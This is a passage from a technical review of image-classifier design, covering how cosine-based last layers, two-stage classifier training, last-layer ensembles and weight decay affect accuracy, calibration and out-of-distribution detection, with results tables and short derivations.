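The scale $s$ is necessary because a cosine never exceeds 1. With ten classes, a cosine of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine would give a confidence of only 23% without it. The network predicts a separate $s$ for each input from its features:

$$s = \exp\{\mathrm{BN}(w_s^\top h + b_s)\}.$$

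BN is batch normalization, which standardizes a value across a batch of training inputs and then applies a learned multiplier and offset. The exponential keeps $s$ positive, so $s$ changes the confidence but not the predicted class. The OOD score is the largest cosine before it is multiplied by $s$.

If the top class has a cosine of 0.9 and nine others each have 0.2, confidence is 79% when $s = 5$ and 99% when $s = 10$, but the OOD score is 0.9 in both cases. One could therefore recalibrate a trained Scaled Cosine network by multiplying every $s$ by the same positive number, without changing its accuracy or OOD ranking. Temperature scaling can change the OOD ranking of a network that uses MSP as its OOD score. A conflict could still arise during training, when the predicted class, the confidence and the OOD score all depend on the same features.

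Techapanurak and colleagues trained two types of image network, DenseNet and WRN-28-10 (a wide ResNet with 28 layers), with an ordinary last layer and with a cosine one. The ordinary networks used MSP as the OOD score. The results are averages over five runs:

| Network and training data | Accuracy, ordinary → cosine | AUROC on house numbers (SVHN) | AUROC on food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.11% → 94.92% | 90.28% → 99.11% | 89.87% → 93.98% |
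| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.97% → 75.65% | 77.36% → 96.90% | 84.38% → 90.79% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.99% → 95.72% | 94.43% → 99.52% | 89.71% → 93.95% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.04% → 78.53% | 79.82% → 97.52% | 89.25% → 92.53% |

Detection improved and accuracy fell in every case. The loss of accuracy was small on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was 1.3 points for DenseNet and 2.5 for WRN-28-10, far more than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using the cosine network only for detection and an ordinary one for classification if the loss matters. That would restore the accuracy, but the system would need two networks. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), which introduced IsoMax, a forerunner of the IsoMax+ and DisMax last layers, criticizes Scaled Cosine for this loss.

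The comparison changes both the training and the OOD score, so it does not show how much of the gain came from each. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) separates the two by taking networks that are already trained, removing the offsets, and scaling the weights and features to length one. This kept most of the OOD detection performance with little loss of accuracy. Replacing each class's weight vector with the mean of that class's training features then greatly improved detection. The angles of features in ordinary networks are therefore already useful for OOD detection. Classifying by angle also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly by itself, so the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 probably arises during training.

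Techapanurak and colleagues say they do not know why their method works so well. In their two-dimensional plots of the features, the cosine network's classes formed looser clusters than the ordinary network's, and OOD images overlapped less with those clusters. This fits the idea that squeezing each class into a tight cluster helps accuracy but discards information that a detector needs. However, such plots distort distances, and they do not show whether the looser clusters caused the smaller overlap.

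The loss of accuracy also depends on how the network is trained. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, repeated the comparison with a 50-layer ResNet on five other datasets. They trained some networks from scratch and started others from weights already trained on ImageNet:

| Accuracy | Dogs | Plants | Food | Birds | Cars |
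|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary layer | 26.7% | 94.1% | 75.5% | 24.7% | 18.2% |
| From scratch, cosine layer | 36.2% | 95.8% | 76.6% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Pretrained, ordinary layer | 79.4% | 95.2% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 77.6% |
| Pretrained, cosine layer | 78.5% | 92.7% | 79.2% | 70.1% | 73.7% |

The cosine layer raised accuracy on all five datasets for networks trained from scratch, but lowered it on all five for networks that started from ImageNet weights. The drop may have occurred because the pretrained features were learned with an ordinary last layer. The gains from scratch are less impressive than they look, because three of the ordinary networks trained that way had accuracy below 30%.

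The cosine layer improved detection of unfamiliar classes both with and without pretraining. For networks trained on 20 dog breeds, with five other breeds as OOD data, it raised AUROC from 61.1% to 68.8% from scratch and from 88.7% to 94.1% with pretraining. The pretrained figures may be too optimistic because ImageNet includes some of the five OOD breeds. With food photographs, the gains were only about one point. Depending on whether the network is pretrained, the same change to the last layer can improve both accuracy and detection, or improve detection but reduce accuracy.

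### Removing weight decay from the cosine layer

Scaled Cosine has another unusual feature: Techapanurak and colleagues apply weight decay to the rest of the network but not to the last layer. They tested this choice on WRN-28-10, with shrunken photographs from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. They also tried a design from face recognition that puts two layers, instead of one, after the main network:

| Final layers | Weight decay on the last layer | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
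|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 95.16% | 91.30% |
| One | No | 97.66% | 95.84% |
| Two | Yes | 94.71% | 87.55% |
| Two | No | 89.90% | 86.96% |

Removing decay helped considerably with one final layer, but with two it made detection worse, especially on CIFAR-10.

In an ordinary last layer, weight decay directly affects confidence. Halving all the layer's weights and offsets would halve the logits, just as temperature scaling with $T = 2$ does. In a cosine layer, halving a weight vector does not change the cosine score, because the formula divides by the vector's length. Weight decay can therefore affect the scores only by changing the training steps.

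To see how, let $L(w)$ be the training loss as a function of one class's weight vector. Since length does not matter, $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Two facts follow:

1. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $w^\top \nabla L(w) = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector.
2. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(\alpha w) = \nabla L(w)/\alpha$, so a vector twice as long has a gradient half as large.

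Let $G$ be the size of the gradient for a vector of length one that points in the same direction as $w$. With learning rate $\eta$, a step moves $w$ sideways by $\eta G/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing by the length of $w$ gives the angle through which it turns, in radians:

$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\eta G}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The quantity $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ is called the effective learning rate. Doubling the length of the weights cuts it to a quarter.

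A sideways step also makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. Weight decay makes it shorter. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) describes these opposing effects. With decay coefficient $\lambda$, one step changes the squared length by approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} - 2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Under plain gradient descent, the two terms balance when the vector turns by $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians per step. Techapanurak and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with an initial learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.0005, which would give 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree.

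Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and their direction changes more and more slowly. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports this in networks with batch normalization, where the length of most layers' weights also has no effect on the output. The effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, which corresponds to weights about 3.2 times as long, but with decay it stayed roughly constant until the next scheduled change in the learning rate.

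Newer theory suggests that the balance is only approximate. Amin (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the balance point is unstable under a constant learning rate, so training keeps moving away from it and returning.

The ordinary last layer of a classifier is an exception to this account, as *FixNorm* (2021) points out, because the length of its weights affects the output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that, in a small network, the same decay coefficient shrank the layers whose weight length did not matter far more than it shrank the ordinary output layer. The effect of decay on an ordinary last layer is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a cosine layer.

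For Scaled Cosine, removing decay probably lets the class directions settle while the features keep adapting at the usual pace. This could help or hurt. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) describes the extremes: if weights grow without limit, learning stops, and if they shrink too much, the steps become so large that training fails. The best pace in between may differ between networks with one final layer and networks with two, which could explain the opposite results. A simpler explanation may be that Techapanurak and colleagues also exempted the branch that predicts $s$ from decay. That would have let its learned multiplier and offset grow, and the scale strongly affects detection. When they fixed the scale at 128, AUROC was 94.82% for CIFAR-100 but only 62.02% for CIFAR-10.

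The ablation reports AUROC on a single OOD dataset, without accuracy or ECE. It shows that weight decay on the last layer can affect detection, but not whether removing it worsens accuracy or calibration. The 2.5-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 can't be attributed to removing the decay, because the ordinary network it is measured against also differs in the cosine and the scale.

### Generalized ODIN

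Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at a very similar last layer from a different argument. A normal classifier assumes that every input is ID, so its probability for a class is really a ratio:

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an OOD image has a probability of only 0.1 of being ID, and a probability of 0.09 of being both ID and a cat. The ratio is 0.9, so the classifier reports 90% confidence in "cat" although both parts of the ratio are small. Hsu and colleagues therefore give the network a separate numerator and denominator. The logit of class $k$ is

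$$z_k = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)},$$

where $h_k(x)$ is a score for the class (not the feature vector $h$) and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the features. The OOD score is the largest $h_k(x)$, or alternatively $g(x)$. Nothing in the training data tells the network what either part should be, so the hope is that this structure alone encourages it to learn a useful split.

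Hsu and colleagues tried three versions of $h_k$: the ordinary weighted sum, the negative squared distance between the features and $w_k$, and the cosine. The cosine version is almost the same as Scaled Cosine, with $1/g$ in place of $s$. They apply no weight decay to the weights in $h_k$ because these act as class centres. This reason is strongest for the distance version, where decay would pull every centre towards zero. In the cosine version, decay affects only the size of the training steps.

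On CIFAR-100, all three versions lowered the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet. Dropout, which here set a random 70% of the features to zero at each training step, recovered much of the loss:

| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Ordinary network | Weighted sum | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 78.5% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| With dropout | 78.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |

The gap between the ordinary network and the cosine version shrank from 2.7 points to 1.0. On CIFAR-10, where there was less room for improvement, the same network lost at most 0.3 points even without dropout.

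Hsu and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from the extra freedom of $g$. The network can raise the logit of the correct class by raising $h_k$ or lowering $g$. For example, a score of 0.6 with $g = 0.1$ gives the same logit, 6, as a score of 0.9 with $g = 0.15$. Some training images may therefore never get a high $h_k$, because a low $g$ already makes the training loss small.

Dropout improved OOD detection in the weighted-sum version but worsened it in the distance and cosine versions, perhaps because hiding features disturbs the measurement of distances and angles. It improved accuracy in both the weighted-sum and cosine versions. This suggests that the trade-off in the cosine version comes from combining dropout with the cosine, not from a general conflict between accuracy and detection.

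The gains in detection were large on the usual benchmarks. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN) as OOD data, AUROC rose from 78.1% for MSP to 95.9% for the cosine version. However, this result includes a step from ODIN, an earlier detection method, that alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its score. This step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the complete method does not meet the definition of a single deterministic network. Hsu and colleagues also tested the new last layers without it. All three versions beat ordinary networks when trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but the weighted sum failed on CIFAR-100 unless they added dropout.

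On DomainNet, a larger set of images in several styles, the method worked less well on near OOD data. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs from 173 classes. The cosine version raised AUROC from 81.8% to 89.1% when the OOD data were sketches of other classes, but lowered it from 75.1% to 69.8% when they were photographs of other classes. Its accuracy was also lower, at 72.2% against 73.6%.

Altering the images may have caused this failure, since ODIN itself scored only 69.9% on the same photographs. Techapanurak and Okatani found a similar pattern with new dog breeds and foods, where a cosine layer without the extra step did better than MSP and ODIN did worse.

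### Training the classifier separately

In all these experiments, the features changed along with the last layer. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, avoid this by training in two stages:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Freeze the layers that produce the features.
3. Replace the classifier with new layers that start from random weights.
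4. Train only the new layers, on the same training data.

Their new classifier has three layers, so they retrain more than the last layer. They also propose a variational version. For each input, it produces a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, draws random vectors from that distribution, classifies each one and averages the probabilities. A training penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Unlike the plain version, the variational version is not a single deterministic network, because it samples at prediction time.

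Jordahn and Olmos trained one WRN-28-10 per dataset and repeated the second stage ten times. The variational results here use ten samples per prediction:

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.53% | 5.88% | 89.1% |
| | Two-stage, plain | 92.59% | 2.18% | 87.4% |
| | Two-stage, variational | 92.58% | 1.27% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 71.56% | 21.74% | 78.5% |
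| | Two-stage, plain | 71.26% | 7.07% | 82.3% |
| | Two-stage, variational | 71.93% | 5.83% | 79.1% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.07% | 3.48% | 94.5% |
| | Two-stage, plain | 95.10% | 0.43% | 93.5% |
| | Two-stage, variational | 94.76% | 0.47% | 87.2% |

The plain version greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its detection was slightly worse on two datasets and better on the third. The variational version's detection worsened much more on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its accuracy also fell when it used only one random sample per prediction, to 69.18% on CIFAR-100.

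The extra layers do not explain the better calibration. When Jordahn and Olmos trained the same enlarged network in one stage on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 6.74%. They suggest that joint training lets a network lower its loss by moving training examples further from the boundaries between classes, which makes it overconfident, and that freezing the features prevents this. The new classifier's shorter training could also explain the improvement. In the plain version, the classifier reached its best validation loss after an average of 1.2 epochs. Stopping there may limit overconfidence, much as Berta and colleagues' choice of stopping point does.

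The drop in detection is easier to interpret, because the second stage leaves the features unchanged. Temperature scaling also lowered AUROC, to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on SVHN, almost the same as the plain version. The OOD score must therefore depend on the network's probabilities, and recalibration probably reordered some inputs. A nearest-neighbour score computed from the frozen features would have avoided this drop.

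The gain in calibration may also be smaller than it appears. After temperature scaling, the ordinary CIFAR-100 network still had an ECE of 15.24%, far above the 1.26% that Guo and colleagues reached with a different network. The temperature may have been fitted poorly, which would exaggerate the two-stage method's advantage. The benefit also seems to require a large network. In a small network that did not overfit, the plain version lowered ECE only from 1.04% to 0.76%, and accuracy fell from 72.48% to 70.77%.

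### Newer tests of two-stage training

Later experiments found smaller and less consistent benefits. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, tested both versions on four types of network. On CIFAR-10, the plain version made ECE slightly worse for all four, for example from 4.11% to 4.26% for a 50-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-100, it improved ECE for all four, but by much less than in the original experiments. ECE fell from 14.36% to 11.01% for the same ResNet and from 17.85% to 16.82% for a 110-layer one. Average AUROC fell slightly, from 88.07% to 87.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.66% to 78.41% on CIFAR-100.

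The second-stage training settings may explain much of the difference. Jordahn and Olmos used a small learning rate and used validation loss to decide when to stop. Ni and colleagues added 40 epochs at a high learning rate of 0.1, which may have given the new classifier enough time to become overconfident again. Ni and colleagues also used only one random seed, so small differences could be due to chance.

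*Calibration in One Go*, which Olmos co-wrote, reports a more serious failure of the variational version. On a 101-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the variational version lowered accuracy from 65.04% to 52.71%. AUROC fell from 83.97% to 79.23% on CIFAR-10 and by about one point on CIFAR-100. The original finding that it preserves accuracy therefore does not hold for every network.

Ni and colleagues developed their own form of two-stage training, called MaC-Cal. During the second stage, it randomly switches off some of the classifier's weights, and it adjusts the share according to the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training data. The finished network gives deterministic predictions. They added its parts one at a time, which makes it possible to see where a trade-off appears and disappears:

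| Version, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.03% | 16.04% |
| Retrain the classifier with random weights switched off | 77.80% | 13.11% |
| Also stop updates to weights that are off | 76.15% | 2.94% |
| Also use a two-layer classifier | 77.95% | 2.22% |
| Also adapt the share of weights that are off | 77.24% | 1.81% |
| Also make these adjustments smaller over time | 77.88% | 1.73% |

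Stopping the updates greatly improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 1.65 points. A two-layer classifier then recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and improved ECE further. The features were the same throughout, so the temporary trade-off came from the limits of the classifier. MaC-Cal's average AUROC across the four types of network was also slightly higher than ordinary training's, at 88.91% against 88.07% on CIFAR-10 and 79.05% against 78.66% on CIFAR-100.

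*Calibration in One Go* replaces the separate stage with a simpler change: the whole network trains at once, but the last layer has a lower learning rate than the rest. Removing weight decay from a cosine layer probably has a related effect, since it too slows the last layer relative to the features. Results on the 101-layer ResNet were mixed:

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary → slower last layer | NLL | AUROC with MSP |
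|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.77% → 95.84% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 94.78% → 96.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.50% → 89.94% | 0.64 → 0.38 | 83.97% → 87.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.04% → 70.46% | 2.98 → 1.08 | 71.92% → 68.50% |

On SVHN, all three measures improved or stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10 the network lost a little accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it gained accuracy but lost AUROC. That last result depends on the measure, because FPR95 on CIFAR-100 improved from 87.67% to 85.83%. If two of the properties were in fixed conflict, the same one should get worse each time.

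The slower last layer reduced accuracy more clearly on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 74.28% to 68.80%. It was also not always better than simple recalibration. Temperature scaling gave the ordinary CIFAR-10 network the same NLL of 0.38 and left its accuracy at 90.50%, although its AUROC was lower, at 85.09%.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) first trains the features with a contrastive loss, then freezes them and trains a linear last layer with additional terms for calibration. It reports high accuracy and good calibration, which supports the view that one network can have both. But the method changes the training of the features as well as the classifier, so the results do not show how much the separate last layer contributed.

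### Several last layers on one set of features

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, froze all of a WRN-28-10 except its last linear layer. They trained ten copies of that layer, called heads, from different random starts and averaged their predictions. This is a borderline case of a single deterministic network, because it has fixed weights and needs only one forward pass but averages ten classifiers.

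| Training data | Last layer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, places | AUROC, textures | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 95.91% | 2.33% | 90.00% | 89.21% | 93.46% |
| | Ten heads | 95.87% | 0.97% | 91.06% | 89.90% | 92.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 80.84% | 6.83% | 79.41% | 78.52% | 84.00% |
| | Ten heads | 80.58% | 3.64% | 78.77% | 85.55% | 85.86% |

Accuracy did not rise, which Steger and colleagues had expected because the features were the same. Calibration clearly improved, but retraining may not be the only cause, since averaging the heads' predictions tends to lower confidence wherever the heads disagree. The changes in AUROC were mostly small and also have more than one possible cause, because the OOD score was the disagreement among the ten heads in one case and the spread of the original layer's probabilities in the other.

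Retraining can also raise accuracy if the original last layer makes poor use of the features. Steger and colleagues found this with DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes many deliberately ambiguous ones. Training ten new heads on a frozen 18-layer ResNet raised accuracy from 79.97% to 83.53%, lowered ECE from 2.82% to 1.00% and raised OOD AUROC from 97.71% to 99.41%.

Finally, they trained the heads to disagree with one another on a chosen set of extra images. With scrambled training images, the CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 0.62%, but its AUROC on photographs of places fell to 85.89%, from the original network's 90.00%. With Tiny ImageNet photographs instead, ECE was 1.58% and AUROC was 91.64%. Changing the extra images improved detection but worsened calibration while the features stayed fixed, so the last layer alone can create a trade-off between the two. But Tiny ImageNet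 photographs still gave better results than the original last layer on both measures. On CIFAR-100, they also raised AUROC on house numbers from 84.00% to 94.34% and lowered ECE from 6.83% to 4.05%, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

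## Experiments that vary weight decay and the clustering of features

Weight decay is a single number that acts on the whole network, so it suits a direct test for trade-offs. An experiment can raise it step by step, keep everything else fixed, and measure accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Weight decay could affect calibration by shrinking the weights in the last layer, which makes the logits smaller and lowers confidence. It also changes the path that training takes, which could change accuracy. It encourages the features of each class to cluster, which may help out-of-distribution detection.

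### How decay limits confidence

A network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its last layer's weights, which widens the gaps between logits and raises its confidence. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, point out that the weights grow without bound unless weight decay stops them.

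A toy example with two classes gives the size of the effect. Suppose the network has a single weight $w$, and the correct logit leads by exactly $w$ on every training image. With decay written as a penalty, the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-w}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 - p = \lambda w, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}},$$

where $p$ is the confidence. Without decay, only an infinite $w$ satisfies this. With decay, the solution is finite:

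| Decay coefficient $\lambda$ | Lead of the correct logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 96.6% |

We cannot tell from the training images which row is right, because accuracy on them is 100% in every case. If accuracy on new images is 96.6%, a coefficient of 0.01 gives perfect calibration, and a smaller one leaves the network overconfident. Choosing the coefficient for calibration therefore requires held-out data, as temperature scaling does.

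A real network can partly get around this limit by lengthening its feature vectors instead of its last-layer weights. Weight decay on the earlier layers discourages this, but in networks with batch normalization, decay on most of those layers mainly changes how fast the network trains.

Accuracy depends on decay in a different way. D'Angelo and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets at several learning rates. Some ended with the same training loss and overall weight length but different test errors, so the length of the finished weights does not determine accuracy. They argue that decay limits the size of the weights and so stops the training loss from falling to zero. In their account, the random choice of images at each step then keeps disturbing the weights, which steers training towards solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change. On Tiny ImageNet, test error was lowest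 at an intermediate value of the learning rate times the decay coefficient, but there is no reason to expect the same value to give the right confidence.

### Sweeps of the decay coefficient

In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay and found that accuracy and calibration were best at different amounts. More decay at first improved both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), measured before temperature scaling. Accuracy then got worse, but ECE kept improving well past the point of best accuracy and rose slightly only at the strongest settings.

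In *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) suspected that the usual weight decay coefficient for ResNets, 0.0001, was too small to have much effect on confidence, and tried much larger ones. Up to 0.001, stronger decay improved both NLL and ECE. Above 0.001, further gains in calibration came with lower accuracy.

With a weight decay of 0.003, training failed. After about 50 epochs, decay was shrinking the weights more at each step than the gradient was increasing them, and all the weights fell to zero. Such a network has learned nothing, but it gives every class the same probability, so its ECE is zero when the classes are equally common.

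Joo and Chung also worked out how large the logits should have been, by applying temperature scaling to a network trained with the usual decay. No coefficient they tried came close. At 0.001 and below, the logits were still much too large, and from 0.003 they were zero. They therefore left decay at its usual value and added a penalty on the logits themselves. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs, the results were:

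| Training | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.64% | 1.31 | 13.95% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the logits | 76.28% | 1.27 | 7.77% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the logits | 75.84% | 1.07 | 5.52% |

Accuracy and calibration both improved, so keeping the logits small does not in itself make a network less accurate. The penalties often increased the total norm of the weights, which helps explain why weight decay is an imprecise way to control confidence.

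The same networks also scored better at detecting house numbers as OOD inputs. The score rose from 15.98 to 55.51 with the absolute penalty and to 31.47 with the squared one. But this score, unlike AUROC, uses fixed confidence thresholds between 0 and 0.5. A network can raise it by becoming less confident about every input, without getting better at ranking ID inputs above OOD ones.

### Networks with and without decay

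A more recent comparison covers several kinds of data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on photographs (CIFAR-10), news articles, graphs and a table of forest measurements. For each task they chose the decay coefficient with the lowest NLL on held-out data. They were mainly interested in ensembles, but they also report the average results of the single networks:

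| Task | Decay coefficient | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0 | 8.08% | 0.447 | 5.8% |
| | 0.00075 | 4.91% | 0.160 | 1.2% |
| News articles | 0 | 12.09% | 1.085 | 10.3% |
| | 0.000056 | 9.96% | 0.341 | 4.5% |
| Graphs | 0 | 19.02% | 1.072 | 14.3% |
| | 0.0032 | 20.10% | 0.480 | 4.2% |
| Forest cover | 0 | 3.25% | 0.092 | 0.7% |
| | 0.000056 | 3.39% | 0.088 | 0.3% |

Weight decay improved both accuracy and calibration on photographs and news articles. On the other two tasks, it improved calibration but raised the error, by 1.1 points for graphs and 0.14 points for forest cover. Both increases are several times the standard error, so they are probably not due to chance.

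Even so, a slightly smaller coefficient of 0.0027 gave most of the gain in calibration on graphs with little or no loss of accuracy. The error was 19.28%, not clearly different from the result without decay, and ECE was 5.1%. It is odd that such a small change in the coefficient made a difference of 0.8 points, and chance may have contributed.

An ensemble of four networks did best with the smaller coefficient. On three of the four tasks, ensembles did best with less decay than single networks. Averaging several networks already lowers confidence where they disagree, so each can be somewhat overconfident. But averaging only partly substitutes for weight decay. On photographs, an ensemble of four networks without decay had an error of 6.64% and an ECE of 1.8%, both worse than one network with well-chosen decay.

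The effect of weight decay is less clear when training starts from a pretrained network. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection…*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained image networks with decay coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. They measured accuracy and ECE on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, for example artworks when the training data contained photographs, cartoons and sketches. These ECE results therefore don't measure calibration on ID data.

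Naganuma and colleagues describe the same ECE plots in two incompatible ways, once as showing no clear trend across the three weight decay coefficients and once as showing that stronger decay improved ECE. In the second description, they also report that stronger decay lowered accuracy on three datasets whose styles differ widely but raised it on a fourth that combines similar collections of photographs. If the same plots support both descriptions, any general effect on ECE must be weak.

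The short training may be one reason. Each network trained for 5,000 steps, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, and allowing for momentum, the strongest decay would shrink a weight with no loss gradient by about 39% over the run, and the weakest by only 0.5%. The starting weights also reflect whatever decay was used in pretraining.

### Does the gain survive recalibration?

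A user can apply temperature scaling to any of these networks at almost no cost. The more useful question is therefore which network is better calibrated afterwards. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, asked this about three other ways to restrain confidence during training:

- Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class and slightly above 0 for the others.
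- The logit penalty is the one on absolute size that Joo and Chung had recommended.
- Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the network already classifies confidently.

They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller network on newsgroup posts, five times each. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Newsgroups |
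|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.03% → 0.72% | 6.43% → 0.95% | 19.53% → 1.35% | 20.82% → 3.11% |
| Label smoothing | 1.84% → 1.35% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 5.85% → 5.22% |
| Logit penalty | 1.85% → 1.22% | 2.93% → 2.71% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 13.31% → 2.71% |
| Focal loss | 1.01% → 0.80% | 3.00% → 1.39% | 2.34% → 2.14% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

Before recalibration, the ordinary network was the worst calibrated on every dataset. After recalibration, it was the best calibrated on all but the newsgroup posts, where the logit penalty did better. The ordinary network's lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. It was also more accurate than most of the alternatives. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 64.64%, compared with 63.73% for label smoothing, 63.07% for the logit penalty and 60.36% for focal loss.

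Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost information about which images are hard. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, assuming that networks learn hard images later. In ordinary networks, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated easy images from hard ones. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed these logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped, and temperature scaling cannot restore the difference.

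Lost information cannot be the whole explanation, because a network that gave every image the same confidence could still have an ECE of zero. The remaining calibration errors must also follow a pattern that a single temperature cannot correct. Results with histogram binning, a more flexible method, support this. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ECE to 0.94% with label smoothing and 0.74% with ordinary training, a much smaller gap than after temperature scaling.

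The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the regularized networks, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its ECE before recalibration. Their curves show that stronger label smoothing leads to worse ECE after temperature scaling, so a weaker setting would probably have done better in the final comparison.

They did not vary weight decay, and their result may not carry over to it, because decay can improve accuracy considerably and temperature scaling cannot. The single CIFAR-10 networks of Fredsgaard and Schmidt misclassified 8.08% of images without decay and 4.91% with it. But the result casts doubt on the value of raising decay beyond the point of best accuracy, as Guo and colleagues did in their sweep. Temperature scaling may have improved calibration at least as much without any loss of accuracy. It would be sensible to choose the decay coefficient by NLL after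 temperature scaling, which is how Berta and colleagues choose when to stop training.

### From weight decay to neural collapse

None of these studies varies weight decay and reports accuracy, calibration and OOD detection for the same networks. The link between decay and detection is therefore indirect, and runs through neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues after the network classifies almost all its training data correctly. It has four signs:

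1. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With three classes they point 120° apart, and with ten classes about 96°.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

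Neural collapse differs from feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Tight clusters of training features leave more empty space around them. OOD inputs become easier to detect if they land in that space, but harder to detect if the network maps them into the clusters. The four signs of neural collapse describe only the training data, so they do not show where OOD inputs will land.

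Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, studied weight decay in more than 3,900 training runs with small image networks. Without weight decay, neural collapse did not appear within a realistic length of training. Increasing it strengthened the collapse, until the decay was so strong that the network failed to learn.

Part of the reason follows from a short calculation. In a fully collapsed network, the weight vectors of the classes are evenly spaced around zero, so they add up to zero. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is

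$$(p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities $p_k$ add up to one, and so do the $y_k$, which means that the gradients for all classes add up to zero. A step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, and only decay can shrink it. After $t$ steps the sum is

$$\sum_k w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^t \sum_k w_k^{(0)}.$$

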